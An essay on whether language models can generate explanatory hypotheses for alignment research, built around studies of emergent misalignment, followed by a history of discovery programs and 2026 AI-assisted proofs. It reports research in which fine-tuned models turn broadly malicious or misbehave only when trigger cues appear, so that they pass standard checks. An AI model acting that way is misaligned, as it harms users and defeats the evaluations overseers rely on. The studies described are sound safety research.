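# Can language models form explanatory hypotheses well enough to automate alignment research?

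## What an explanatory hypothesis is, and why alignment research needs them

An explanatory hypothesis is a proposed account of why something happens, specific enough to predict observations that nobody has made yet. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have tried to build programs that form such hypotheses. This work now matters for AI safety because several plans for making advanced AI safe rely on AI systems to do much of the alignment research. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, and to find out whether they do.

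The systems that would automate alignment research are built on language models. A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a programming environment, to work towards a goal in many steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. Agents can run experiments on other models, but that doesn't establish whether they can explain the results.

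*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports a result that needs explaining. The researchers took well-behaved language models and fine-tuned them, which means training them a little further, on 6,000 new examples. In each example, an assistant answers a programming request with code that contains a security hole, and gives no warning. When the models were later asked about things unrelated to programming, they sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Their answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect went away when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for teaching purposes, so the code alone can't be the cause.

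### Proposing a hypothesis and accepting it

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the word "abduction" for the next step. Someone observes a surprising fact, sees that it would be unsurprising if some hypothesis were true, and concludes only that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. For example, if fine-tuning on insecure code had switched on a villainous character inside the model, its praise for Nazis would be unsurprising. That is a reason to look for such a character, but not yet a reason to believe it exists.

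Many writers now use "abduction" in a stronger sense, to mean inference to the best explanation, in which a reasoner compares several hypotheses and accepts the one that would best explain the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* points out that Peirce did not quite mean this. The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), a reference work on Peirce, describes his version as both generating explanatory hypotheses and selecting some of them for further scrutiny. Selection matters in practice because it is easy to list twenty possible causes of a model's bad behaviour, but a laboratory has time to test perhaps three.

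Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, connect this to a distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, where hypotheses come from, and the context of justification, where people test them. They argue that a language model works only in the context of discovery. It produces plausible explanations because human writing is full of them, but it does not check them against the world. They make an exception for models joined to other systems, which matters a lot here because an agent that can run code can run a test. They also claim that the model does not really perform abduction and only produces text that looks like it. They may be right, but this matters less to someone who wants to use the hypothesis, because testing a hypothesis doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at it.

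### Four things people call an idea

People who report that an AI system "had a new idea" can mean quite different kinds of output. One kind is an explanation, such as the villainous character above.

A prediction also differs from an explanatory hypothesis. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a text) that test questions produced in models before any harmful fine-tuning. A simple statistical fit to those activations accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation in how badly the models answered the same questions after that fine-tuning. Researchers can use the fit to decide which questions to worry about without knowing why it works. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, makes the same distinction for science in general: people usually give a predictive model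 its problem, data and measure of success, and the model does not necessarily formulate explanations or design the experiment that would decide between them.

A method that raises a score also differs from an explanatory hypothesis. If a developer wants fewer misaligned answers on a fixed set of questions, any training recipe that lowers the count is a success, even if nobody knows why it works. Much of alignment engineering has this form, and tasks that a computer can score automatically (outcome-gradable tasks) are the easiest to hand to an agent. Proofs are another kind of result, and show that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. Theoretical work on alignment needs them, for instance to establish that a scheme for supervising an AI system is guaranteed to have some property. A proof about emergent misalignment would have to start from a mathematical model of fine-tuning, and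 would apply to real networks only as far as that model resembled them.

Explanations are most needed for predicting how a system will behave in situations that nobody has tried. No list of test questions covers everything users will ask, so a developer judging whether a new system is safe must extrapolate from the tests. To know which extrapolations are sound, the developer needs an explanation of why the system behaves as it does. Such judgements are also part of the "fuzzy" work in alignment research, which is hard to supervise because success has no clear criteria and people's judgement is systematically flawed.

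### Two explanations of emergent misalignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) proposes the persona explanation. During pre-training, when a model first learns from text, it learns to represent the many characters in that text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens whatever already makes such answers more likely, including the representations of malicious characters. These characters behave badly in general, so the model does too.

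To look for them, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, many of which a person can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they took the 1,000 that had become most active after fine-tuning and added each one to the normal model's activations. They found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the normal model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. These interventions provide causal evidence, which is stronger than a correlation between the feature and the behaviour.

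Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, proposed a rival explanation. Developers train a model to be harmless only after pre-training, and fine-tuning on insecure code may simply undo that later training, so that the older behaviour returns. Giordani compared three versions of one Qwen model: the pre-trained one, the one trained to be a well-behaved assistant, and the misaligned one. The pre-trained and misaligned versions assigned similar, fairly high probabilities to a harmful reply about wishing to kill dangerous humans, while the well-behaved version assigned it a much lower one. Giordani also measured the direction in activation space from the pre-trained model to the well-behaved one, and found that the misaligned model's deeper layers had moved back along it, towards the pre-trained model. I think this second result is weaker than it looks, because Giordani computed the direction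 from activations on insecure code, which is also what the misaligned model was trained on.

Both explanations fit the original finding, so deciding between them requires a case where they predict different results. One test is to take a model that never had safety training and fine-tune it on bad answers. If the cause is the erosion of safety training, this model has none to erode and should not get much worse than it already was. If the cause is a character from pre-training, the model still has that character and should become misaligned as usual.

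Wang and colleagues had already run this test, using OpenAI's "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Its misalignment score was initially 7%, because of a few narrow problems. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice, it was about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version. When another model, o3-mini, was trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example), the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. These results count heavily against the simple form of the erosion hypothesis. A defender could reply that even a helpful-only model has learned to be a decent assistant, and that fine-tuning erodes this decency. But then the misaligned model should still resemble the pre-trained one, and Zhang and colleagues found that it did so only partly. On 320 questions about harmful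 topics, all seven of their misaligned models scored differently from the pre-trained model, and the average correlation across questions was 0.30.

### A fix that explains nothing

The same OpenAI researchers found a remedy that requires neither explanation. They fine-tuned the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score dropped to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice worked almost as well.

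Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for what such scores miss. They trained models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the coding examples. Mixing good data in with the bad had a similar result. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when told to format the answer as a Python string. They also trained a model on recipes, of which the fish recipes were poisonous. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

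A quick fix can also mislead when the good and bad examples differ in more than quality. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a misaligned model recover after only 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They tested only one model, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's result has the same flaw, but it does show that there can be more than one explanation of what changed when a score falls.

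### What later experiments found

Both explanations have since been revised. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, looked at features that had become less active after fine-tuning, many of which involved answering questions and giving advice. Restoring the most important one brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, yet many of the features that worked best for this caused little misbehavior in the normal model when the researchers turned them down. So fine-tuning seems to remove something protective as well as add something harmful, which restores some support for the erosion account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found the same combination in four openly available models.

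Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the persona structure exists before the harmful training starts. Nadaf had the model read identical replies twice before that training, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and recorded the difference in its activations. Blocking that difference throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the difference to the original model's activations produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. These results strongly support the persona account. The major reservation is that the blocked model did not learn the narrow bad behaviour either, so it may have stayed harmless because the fine-tuning failed.

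The results that fit the persona account least well come from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each test question lay from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. Fine-tuned models gave worse answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning switches on one general evil character. Li and colleagues also took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. This should have reduced misalignment if both models had acquired the same persona, but misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

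Distance from the training data would also predict trouble on fishing trips. But it is a limited explanation, because when Li and colleagues reworded questions without changing their meaning, distance no longer predicted which versions would get worse answers.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) adds a third candidate explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. Costa and Vicente asked models to fill in a morality questionnaire while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Training on secure code also raised the figure to 48%, so much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself. Costa and Vicente think this damage may occur together with a shift towards a darker character, and their data do not rule that out.

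So the simple erosion explanation looks wrong, and features that represent characters have a causal role. It is still unclear how general those characters are and how much depends on the particular training data.

### Judging a hypothesis

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific hypothesis must be testable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. By this measure the erosion account was a good hypothesis. It implied that models without safety training could not become newly misaligned, and the finding that such models were just as susceptible counted against it. An AI system that proposes testable hypotheses may still be doing useful research even if most of them fail.

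The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a good explanation must also be hard to vary, meaning that one cannot change its details and still account for the facts. For example, the Greek myth that explains the seasons by Persephone's yearly return to the underworld would work just as well with other gods and other motives. The tilt of the Earth's axis can't be swapped out this way, because it also determines which hemisphere has winter when the other has summer. "Persona" risks being too easy to vary. If a persona can be general or conditional on the topic, and can appear beside a weakened assistant or a collapsed cast of characters, the word will fit almost any result. The version that names a feature and states the effect of adding or subtracting it is much harder to vary. Fluent writers, human or machine, can easily produce the loose version.

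The novelty of a hypothesis is a separate question. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Don Swanson did this in 1986, as King recounts, when he connected separate medical literatures on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to form a hypothesis that no single publication contained. Exploratory creativity means searching within an accepted set of rules, as when a researcher repeats the insecure-code experiment with medical or financial advice. Transformational creativity means changing the rules so that people can think things they couldn't before. One of Boden's examples is the chemist August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms of benzene form a ring, made when chemists thought of such molecules as strings.

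Critics who call an idea mere recombination mean that it joins existing ideas without adding a new concept or mechanism. Much influential human science is open to the same charge. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined 17.9 million papers and measured how unusual it was for the journals in each reference list to appear together. Papers that drew mainly on very conventional combinations but added a few unusual ones were the most likely to become highly cited, at about twice the average rate. Citations measure influence, not truth, but the result suggests that novelty is a matter of degree. Both of the first explanations of emergent misalignment would fall somewhere in the middle. Researchers already knew that further training can make a network lose what it learned earlier, and they already described language models as simulating characters.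 Giordani and the OpenAI group applied these ideas to a new and puzzling case and ran experiments that could have come out differently.

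## Discovery programs before language models: DENDRAL, AM, BACON and Adam

Nobody can list everything a language model has learned from its training text, so it is hard to tell how much of an idea it produces was already in that text. The discovery programs of the 1960s to the 2000s are easier to judge because people wrote the programs' rules and starting concepts by hand and published descriptions of them. A reader can compare those descriptions with what the programs produced.

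### DENDRAL and Meta-DENDRAL

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg led the DENDRAL project at Stanford University in the 1960s and 1970s. The program worked out a molecule's structure from its formula, which lists how many atoms of each element it contains, and its mass spectrum. An instrument records the spectrum by breaking molecules into charged fragments and measuring how common each fragment mass is. The same atoms can usually fit together in many ways, so DENDRAL systematically generated possible structures, leaving out those that chemical rules or the spectrum excluded. It then predicted each remaining structure's spectrum and ranked the structures by how well the predictions matched the measured spectrum.

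Each structure DENDRAL proposed was an explanatory hypothesis about how a molecule's shape caused it to break into particular pieces. But the program could only propose structures made of the atoms and bonds that chemists had described to it, and chemists also supplied the rules about which bonds break. King calls DENDRAL the first expert system, meaning a program that performs at a specialist's level in a narrow field by searching with the specialist's own knowledge.

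Meta-DENDRAL looked for the rules themselves. It took molecules with known structures, together with their spectra, and produced general statements about which bonds tend to break in which surroundings. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum, two members of the team, reported in 1978 that it had recovered known rules for two classes of molecule and found previously unknown rules for three related families. Chemists had, however, chosen the families and the vocabulary for describing a bond's surroundings.

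### AM and EURISKO

AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the mid-1970s, looked for interesting concepts and conjectures in mathematics and had no data to explain. Lenat supplied about 115 elementary concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and 243 rules of thumb. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) describes how some of the rules worked. AM narrowed a concept if examples of it were very easy to find and broadened it if they were very hard to find. Other rules scored how interesting a concept was, partly by its connections to other interesting concepts, and AM always worked next on the task with the highest score.

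After about an hour of computing time, AM had arrived at the natural numbers and the four operations of arithmetic. It then sorted numbers by how many factors they have, which picked out the primes. It conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It next explored numbers with unusually many factors for their size, which the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had already studied, though the topic seemed new at first. AM could not prove anything, so a person had to decide which of its conjectures were true or important.

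In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalled that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem imminent, but that no generation of automated mathematicians followed. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to learn why it succeeded and failed. That criticism is a little harsh, since Lenat spent years on the question.

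Lenat's *EURISKO* attributes AM's success to the programming language LISP. AM stored each concept as a short piece of LISP code and made new concepts by altering the code. Suppose a piece of code tests whether two lists are equal by comparing their first elements and then doing the same with the rest. If AM deletes the comparison of elements, the remaining code tests whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the concept of number. Because LISP is closely tied to mathematics, small changes to a useful mathematical definition often produced another useful one. When Lenat applied the same operations to AM's rules of thumb, hoping that the program would improve its own methods, the new rules were almost always useless.

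In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown went on to ask "where the meaning really resides" in such discoveries, and gave representation a crucial and unique role. On their account, much of AM's creativity came from the representation Lenat chose before the program ran, apparently without realising how much it would contribute.

For AM's successor, EURISKO, Lenat designed a language in which small changes to a rule would again tend to make sense. The program's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller. Each entrant had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, along with a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the designs, simulated battles, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Its final fleet had 96 ships,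 most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the American national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982.

Lenat reviewed the output after about every twelve hours of computing, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%, adding that neither could have won alone. He acknowledged that EURISKO had mostly found loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

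The tournament fleet was a way to raise a clear score, which elementary mathematics didn't have. In 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO produced about 200 new concepts that people agreed were interesting, but no powerful new rules specific to the field.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON was a series of programs, begun in the late 1970s by Pat Langley and developed with Herbert Simon and others, that searched for equations in tables of measurements. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give its three basic rules, in which X and Y are any two columns of numbers:

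- If X rises as Y rises, define the ratio X/Y and examine its values.
- If X rises as Y falls, define the product XY and examine its values.
- If X is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

We can follow the steps to Kepler's third law using only two planets. Let D be a planet's average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, and P the time it takes to orbit the Sun, in Earth years.

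| | Mercury | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.387 | 5.203 |
| P | 0.241 | 11.86 |
| D/P | 1.606 | 0.439 |
| D²/P | 0.621 | 2.283 |
| D³/P² | 0.998 | 1.001 |

From Mercury to Jupiter, D and P both rise, so the first rule defines D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the second rule multiplies it by D, which gives D²/P. That product rises while D/P falls, so the second rule multiplies them to get D³/P². This is very close to 1 for both planets, so the third rule proposes that it is constant. BACON also has checks that prevent circular steps, such as multiplying D/P by P to get D back.

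Two planets can't establish a law. Simon and colleagues gave figures for all six planets known in Kepler's time to a version of the program called BACON.4. With P in days, D³/P² came to 7.50 × 10⁻⁶ for every planet.

Kepler's third law predicts that a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth takes eight years to complete an orbit, because 4³ = 8². But it does not explain why planets move this way, and Simon and colleagues describe it as closer to a description than an explanation. Kepler's law follows from Newton's law of gravitation, which also refers to mass, a property nobody can determine from distances and times alone. Simon and colleagues suggest that unobserved properties like mass are part of what makes a law seem explanatory.

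BACON.4 could introduce such properties. In one test it received data on five blocks, A to E, which were joined two at a time by a stretched spring and then released. The ratio of the two blocks' accelerations is always the same for a given pair. With A as the first block, the ratios were 1.20 for B, 0.80 for C, 1.60 for D and 1.80 for E. BACON.4 assigned these numbers to the blocks as values of a new property. At this stage the values only restated the data. But when B became the first block, its ratio with C was 0.667, which is 0.80 divided by 1.20, and the same calculation gave its ratios with D and E. The new property is mass, measured in multiples of A's mass. Langley and Zytkow say that the values of specific heat, another property BACON introduced, are also true by definition at first, but that later data could contradict them.

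From the weights and volumes of gases, BACON.4 also worked out that water contains two units of hydrogen for each unit of oxygen. Simon and colleagues denied that it had therefore discovered the atomic theory of how water forms, but they found it hard to specify what was missing. They suggested that a program with an atomic theory would need some internal representation of atoms and a way to rearrange them into molecules.

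### Who did the hard part?

The standing objection to BACON is that its programmers had already done the hard part by choosing the columns of its data table. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, criticise BACON and similar programs for starting from hand-coded representations. They argue that making sense of messy information at an abstract level is a central part of human thought, and that a model that skips it gives a distorted picture of thinking. They also reject the defence that another program could prepare the representation for BACON, because they think perception cannot be separated from the rest of cognition even in principle.

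Kepler had many things he could compare with the planets' orbits, and he spent years trying nested geometric solids and musical harmonies. BACON received only two columns of data, both relevant.

Heeffer's strongest historical evidence against BACON, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, concerns a different law, the law of refraction. Light bends when it passes from air into water, and the sine of its angle in air divided by the sine of its angle in water is constant. BACON.4 had no rules for trying trigonometric functions, so it was given a table that already listed the sines and only had to divide one column by the other. People had been measuring the angles since Ptolemy in the second century, but the law dates from the seventeenth.

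Heeffer also shows that the real data would have misled a program like BACON. Ptolemy's table for light entering water gives refracted angles of 8, 15.5 and 22.5 degrees for arriving angles of 10, 20 and 30, with each increase half a degree smaller than the last. A quadratic formula fits these figures perfectly but is the wrong law. Kepler used a later table with almost the same numbers, noticed the pattern, and concluded that its author had adjusted the measurements to make them orderly. BACON could ignore small errors in its data, but it had no way to detect that someone had adjusted the data to fit a pattern.

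Some of Heeffer's other criticisms are weaker. The first version of BACON found Kepler's law from three invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. Heeffer points out that a quadratic formula also fits them, and suspects that the programmers set up the rules to find Kepler's law instead. But Kepler's law has only one adjustable number, while a quadratic has three and can pass through any three such points. Heeffer's quadratic also gives the real Mercury a period slightly below zero. Heeffer also argues that Kepler started with candidate proportions and then checked them against observations, the reverse of BACON's procedure. This fits Kepler's habits, but as Heeffer says, Kepler left no account of how he reached the third law.

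Simon and colleagues had already answered part of the objection in 1981. They claimed that discovery consists of ordinary problem solving, and that BACON carried out some of it with a few rules that mention neither planets nor gases. The same rules recovered Ohm's law of electric current and the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. They also listed the parts of science that BACON left out, including designing experiments and inventing instruments. They conceded that neither AM nor BACON.4 had found anything unknown to science, and that until such a program did, critics could say its programmers had given it the answer. They knew of no formal test for this charge, so people could only inspect the program for assumptions tailored to the result. They judged both programs reasonably free of such assumptions.

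Langley and Zytkow later claimed more modestly that BACON was a "sufficient" model, meaning that it could reach the same laws as the scientists, though not by the same steps. They also admitted that people gave it the variables and the values to try, and that it did not choose new measurements based on earlier results.

*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* describes an experiment in which 14 people received Kepler's data without knowing that it concerned planets. Four found the law and a fifth came very close, using methods similar to BACON's. So BACON's way of searching for a formula does resemble people's. But if four of the 14 could find the formula with no knowledge of astronomy, finding it was probably not the main thing that delayed Kepler during the seventeen years he worked on the observations. The participants did, however, have the advantage of modern algebra.

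As the critics say, choosing the columns was a large part of the discovery. But BACON also contributed a term of its own, since nobody had given it a column for mass.

### Swanson and undiscovered knowledge

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist, proposed a hypothesis that required no new terms. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets, the cells that form clots, less likely to stick together. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help these patients.

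The method looks for cases where one literature links A to B, another links B to C, and nobody has linked A to C. Swanson did much of the work himself by searching databases and reading, and later developed software called Arrowsmith with Neil Smalheiser to help find such connections. The inferred link between A and C is far from certain. Fish oil might change blood viscosity too little to matter, or affect circulation in some other way that cancels the benefit. Common words such as "blood" also connect almost any two medical topics, so most links a search finds are worthless, and somebody has to pick out the few worth testing.

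In 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a double-blind trial of fish oil in 32 patients with Raynaud's. The oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients with the primary form and did not help those whose Raynaud's came with another disease. The trial was small, but it shows that an idea formed purely by recombination can give doctors something specific to test.

### Adam

The robot scientist Adam, built by King and colleagues, could carry out its own tests. It worked on baker's yeast, one of the best-studied organisms in biology. For some chemical reactions that must take place in yeast, biologists did not know which gene produces the enzyme responsible. Adam searched for genes that produce the same kind of enzyme in other organisms and proposed yeast genes with similar sequences as candidates.

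Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to work out the consequences of each hypothesis. For example, if a certain gene encodes the enzyme, then a strain without that gene should grow differently when given particular nutrients. Adam selected experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses, and its robotic equipment grew the yeast and measured the growth. Adam then revised the probability of each hypothesis and chose what to test next.

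In a 2009 *Science* paper, King and colleagues reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 that had no previous evidence behind them. The researchers then checked Adam's conclusions with manual experiments. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. That description seems fair, although King built Adam and so is not a neutral judge.

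Adam therefore met the standard that Simon and colleagues had set, and Meta-DENDRAL had arguably met it thirty years earlier. However, the objection about representation still applies to Adam, because King's team chose yeast, supplied the model of its metabolism and fixed the form of every hypothesis, which was that a particular gene encodes a particular enzyme. Adam's findings were new to biology, but they filled gaps in an existing scheme, so this was exploratory creativity in Boden's terms.

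Adam's successor, Eve, searched for drugs. Like Adam, it ran experiments in a cycle, but King describes its work as less about competing explanations than about searching efficiently for compounds that work. He traces today's self-driving laboratories, which choose and run experiments automatically within a fixed domain, back to Eve.

### Questions for later systems

These cases suggest asking, of any discovery credited to an AI system, who chose the problem, who chose the terms, and who checked the result. People chose the problem in nearly every case. AM had the most freedom, but Lenat wrote its definition of "interesting".

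Researchers don't have to give a language model a column for viscosity or a list of yeast genes, because its training text already contains most of the vocabulary of science. That lets Co-Scientist and Robin, two recent systems built on language models, propose biomedical hypotheses across many diseases. But the vocabulary still comes from people. A system that explains something in familiar terms may have done what Swanson did, which can be very useful, but it is harder to introduce a property that nobody had named and that predicts new measurements, as mass did for the blocks.

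Checking was easy for BACON, which only had to compare an equation with a table of data, and for EURISKO, which could simulate another battle. Adam needed a laboratory, and testing Swanson's hypothesis required patients and took three years. Producing hypotheses much faster will not shorten such experiments.

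## The claim that language models only recombine, and the mathematical results of 2026

A language model has far more to draw on than BACON or Adam had, but sceptics say it can still only rearrange what people have already written.

### The argument from training on human text

Because a language model learns to predict human writing, its explanations should resemble those people have already given. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a model asked why a car might not start on a cold morning. It suggests a weak battery or thick engine oil, then settles on the battery, much as a mechanic would. They argue that the model still has no grasp of cars. A person who sees smoke infers that there is a real fire somewhere, whereas a model has learned that texts about smoke often mention fire as the cause.

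This difference should matter mainly for new problems, because nobody has written down the right explanation. The model will then tend to give the explanation of a similar problem, which will sound just as convincing if it is wrong. Floridi and colleagues add that a person may ask for more information before explaining something, while a model usually guesses anyway, which they call "over-abduction". If they are right, models will be least reliable on new problems, where science most needs new hypotheses.

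They also answer apparent counterexamples. When a model beats people on a reasoning test, they suggest that it may have seen many similar problems in training. They would take it as confirmation that a model could not do abduction alone if developers one day added an "abduction engine" to it. Each answer may be correct in particular cases, but together the answers can explain away almost any success, which makes the argument hard to test. They also give little weight to training by reward, which can strengthen whatever steps lead to a correct answer, including steps that no person would have written.

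### What counted as an insight in 2025

The researcher Cole Wyeth made a version of the claim that is much easier to test. Wyeth wrote that language models had proved no theorems that anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". In 2025 Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment theory, asked readers of an online forum for counterexamples in a post titled "Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?"

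Demski thought there might be some, because a model can piece together facts that no single text contains. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris. This is a small explanatory hypothesis, since it accounts for all the distances and predicts others, although people already knew where Paris was.

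The examples of new knowledge were harder to judge. Demski had heard a rumour about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere online. If the story is true, it would count as an example of new knowledge.

Another reader suggested FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that had found a record-sized cap set, with 512 points in eight dimensions. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, where no three of the points lie on a line. FunSearch used a language model to write millions of programs and an evolutionary search to keep the better ones. A critic replied that the model was only one component of a larger search system, and that the system had not gone on to produce more theorems.

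In a third example, language models proposed an interesting conjecture for a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez and found a more elegant proof than the human one. They also wrote many wrong proofs, which the mathematicians had to discard. One reader argued that the models deserved part of the credit, because human insight also involves producing many bad ideas and discarding most of them. Here the models produced the ideas and people did the discarding. The reader warned that if people gave models no credit until they could do both, they would be surprised when that happened.

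Wyeth was not persuaded, partly because the authors had already proved the result themselves. But Wyeth said that a proof of any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose.

### Two proofs from late 2026

Waves can focus, as light does through a lens. In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, that extreme focusing can only be brief, so a wave is much less concentrated at a typical moment than at its peak. Guth, Wang and Zhang proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019. On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved it in every dimension. The next day OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step.

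The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment of length one in every direction. Wang and Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, written for the Chinese technology site DoNews, that the key to the proof was a new auxiliary partial differential equation. Using an auxiliary equation is an old strategy. Mathematicians often introduce an equation that is not part of the original problem because its solutions help to control the ones they care about.

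The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules that turn one vector into another while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator maps it into itself. For example, a rotation in three dimensions maps its axis into itself. In a finite-dimensional complex space of more than one dimension, every operator has an invariant subspace besides the two trivial ones, zero and the whole space. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the same is true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting that matters most for mathematical physics. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class, but these did not settle the question for Hilbert spaces.

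In December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, with a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude built the operator as a limit of simpler ones, each of which extends a nilpotent operator on a finite-dimensional space. (A nilpotent operator turns every vector into zero when applied enough times.) On 5 November, during the work, Claude read a construction from an OpenAI result of the previous month. OpenAI had been looking for an operator with no hyperinvariant subspaces. A subspace is hyperinvariant if every operator that commutes with the given one maps it into itself. This was a more modest aim, because an operator with no hyperinvariant subspaces can still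 have ordinary invariant ones.

OpenAI's construction keeps its building blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. Each such projection picks out a subspace that the operator maps into itself, which a full counterexample must not have. Claude's construction instead links copies of the same block through small perturbations. Claude finished the proof on 14 November, nine days after reading OpenAI's construction. The proof draws heavily on that construction, as Claude's paper acknowledges, but the change from projections to perturbations was the one the harder problem required.

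Both proofs pass Wyeth's test. The problems were decades old, and nobody had posed them for a machine to solve. Specialists who knew the standard techniques had failed to find these arguments. One can still call the proofs recombination, since auxiliary equations are a standard technique and Claude adapted someone else's construction. But if "recombination" covers these proofs, it also covers much of the best human mathematics and no longer describes a limit on what models can do.

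### Where the sceptics still have a point

Not every AI-assisted result contains an idea like this. In November 2026, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, described the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions that are fractions, apart from a finite number of exceptions. The record had been 29 since 2024. With the help of AI, people raised it to 32 within a few months, after searching roughly 10 billion billion curves.

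All the new curves came from a technique, introduced by the mathematician Noam Elkies in 2006, of slicing a particular surface in the right way. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has since found several other surfaces that work about as well. Nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit, and Blair Butler, one of the searchers, thinks answering this would take "some kind of genuine new idea". Lewis Combes, another searcher, sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

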